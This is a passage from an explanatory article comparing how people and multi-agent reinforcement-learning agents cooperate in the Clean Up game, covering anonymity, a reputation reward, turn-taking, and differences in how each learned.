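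The researchers, from Google DeepMind, had 120 people play in fixed groups of five for seven episodes in each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour, and on-screen bars showed how much everyone had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players looked alike, and people saw only their own bar. Groups cleaned significantly more and earned more points when players were identifiable. They organised the work by taking turns at the river rather than dividing it into territories, and groups that took turns more tended to earn more.

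The agents each had their own network and learned from their own experience. Rewarding them only for apples would not have worked, since ordinary self-interested agents generally fail to cooperate in Clean Up. Hughes and colleagues therefore added a reward for reputation:

−α × (shortfall below the group's average cleaning) − β × (excess above it).

With α around 2.7 and β around 0.18, an agent's penalty for cleaning less than average was about 15 times its penalty for cleaning more than average by the same amount. The agents also received a measure of how much each visible player had recently cleaned. With these additions, they too took turns and cleaned more when they were identifiable.

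The match on anonymity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers designed much of it into the experiment. They set cleaning as the behavior that counted, rewarded agents for keeping up with the others, and added heavy noise to the information about others' cleaning in the anonymous condition. Hughes and colleagues do not claim that reputation is the only possible explanation.

Turn-taking is more convincing because nobody programmed it explicitly. Hughes and colleagues suggest that it is easier for agents to discover than dividing the river into territories. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, the apples soon start to run out, so the others learn when to go and clean. By contrast, five players moving at random would almost never stay in five separate parts of the river. The reputation reward may also have helped, since it penalises an agent for leaving the cleaning to others.

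### Different histories behind similar behaviour

The people in Clean Up played for about 28 minutes, or 28,000 time steps. Each agent trained for 100 million steps, more than 3,500 times as many. Separate populations of agents trained for the two conditions, whereas the same people adjusted to both within one session. Apples also grew back faster for people in their version of the game than for agents in theirs.

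People could manage with so little practice because they had completed tutorials on how cleaning affects the apples and already knew what it means to do one's share or to be seen shirking. The agents had to learn even how to move towards an apple. Similar final behaviour could therefore come from trial and error in the agents and from existing habits in people.

The starting point can decide the outcome of a Stag Hunt, which makes it hard to compare simulated learners with people in these small games. The experimenter chooses where a simulated learner starts, whereas people start from their reading of the payoffs and their expectations of strangers. In the pooled Stag Hunts, between 41% and 91% of people chose stag in the first round, depending on the payoffs, before they had received any reward.

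People also keep using what they know once play begins. Hausladen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that combined reinforcement learning with beliefs about other players fitted people's choices better than either did alone. A model with more parameters can fit data more easily, so a stricter test is to fit the model to one experiment and then predict another with the same parameters. The black box and standard public goods games suit this test because they can have the same payoffs but give players different information. A learner that uses only its own rewards should behave identically in both, so any difference in how people play the two games must come from something the learner leaves out.
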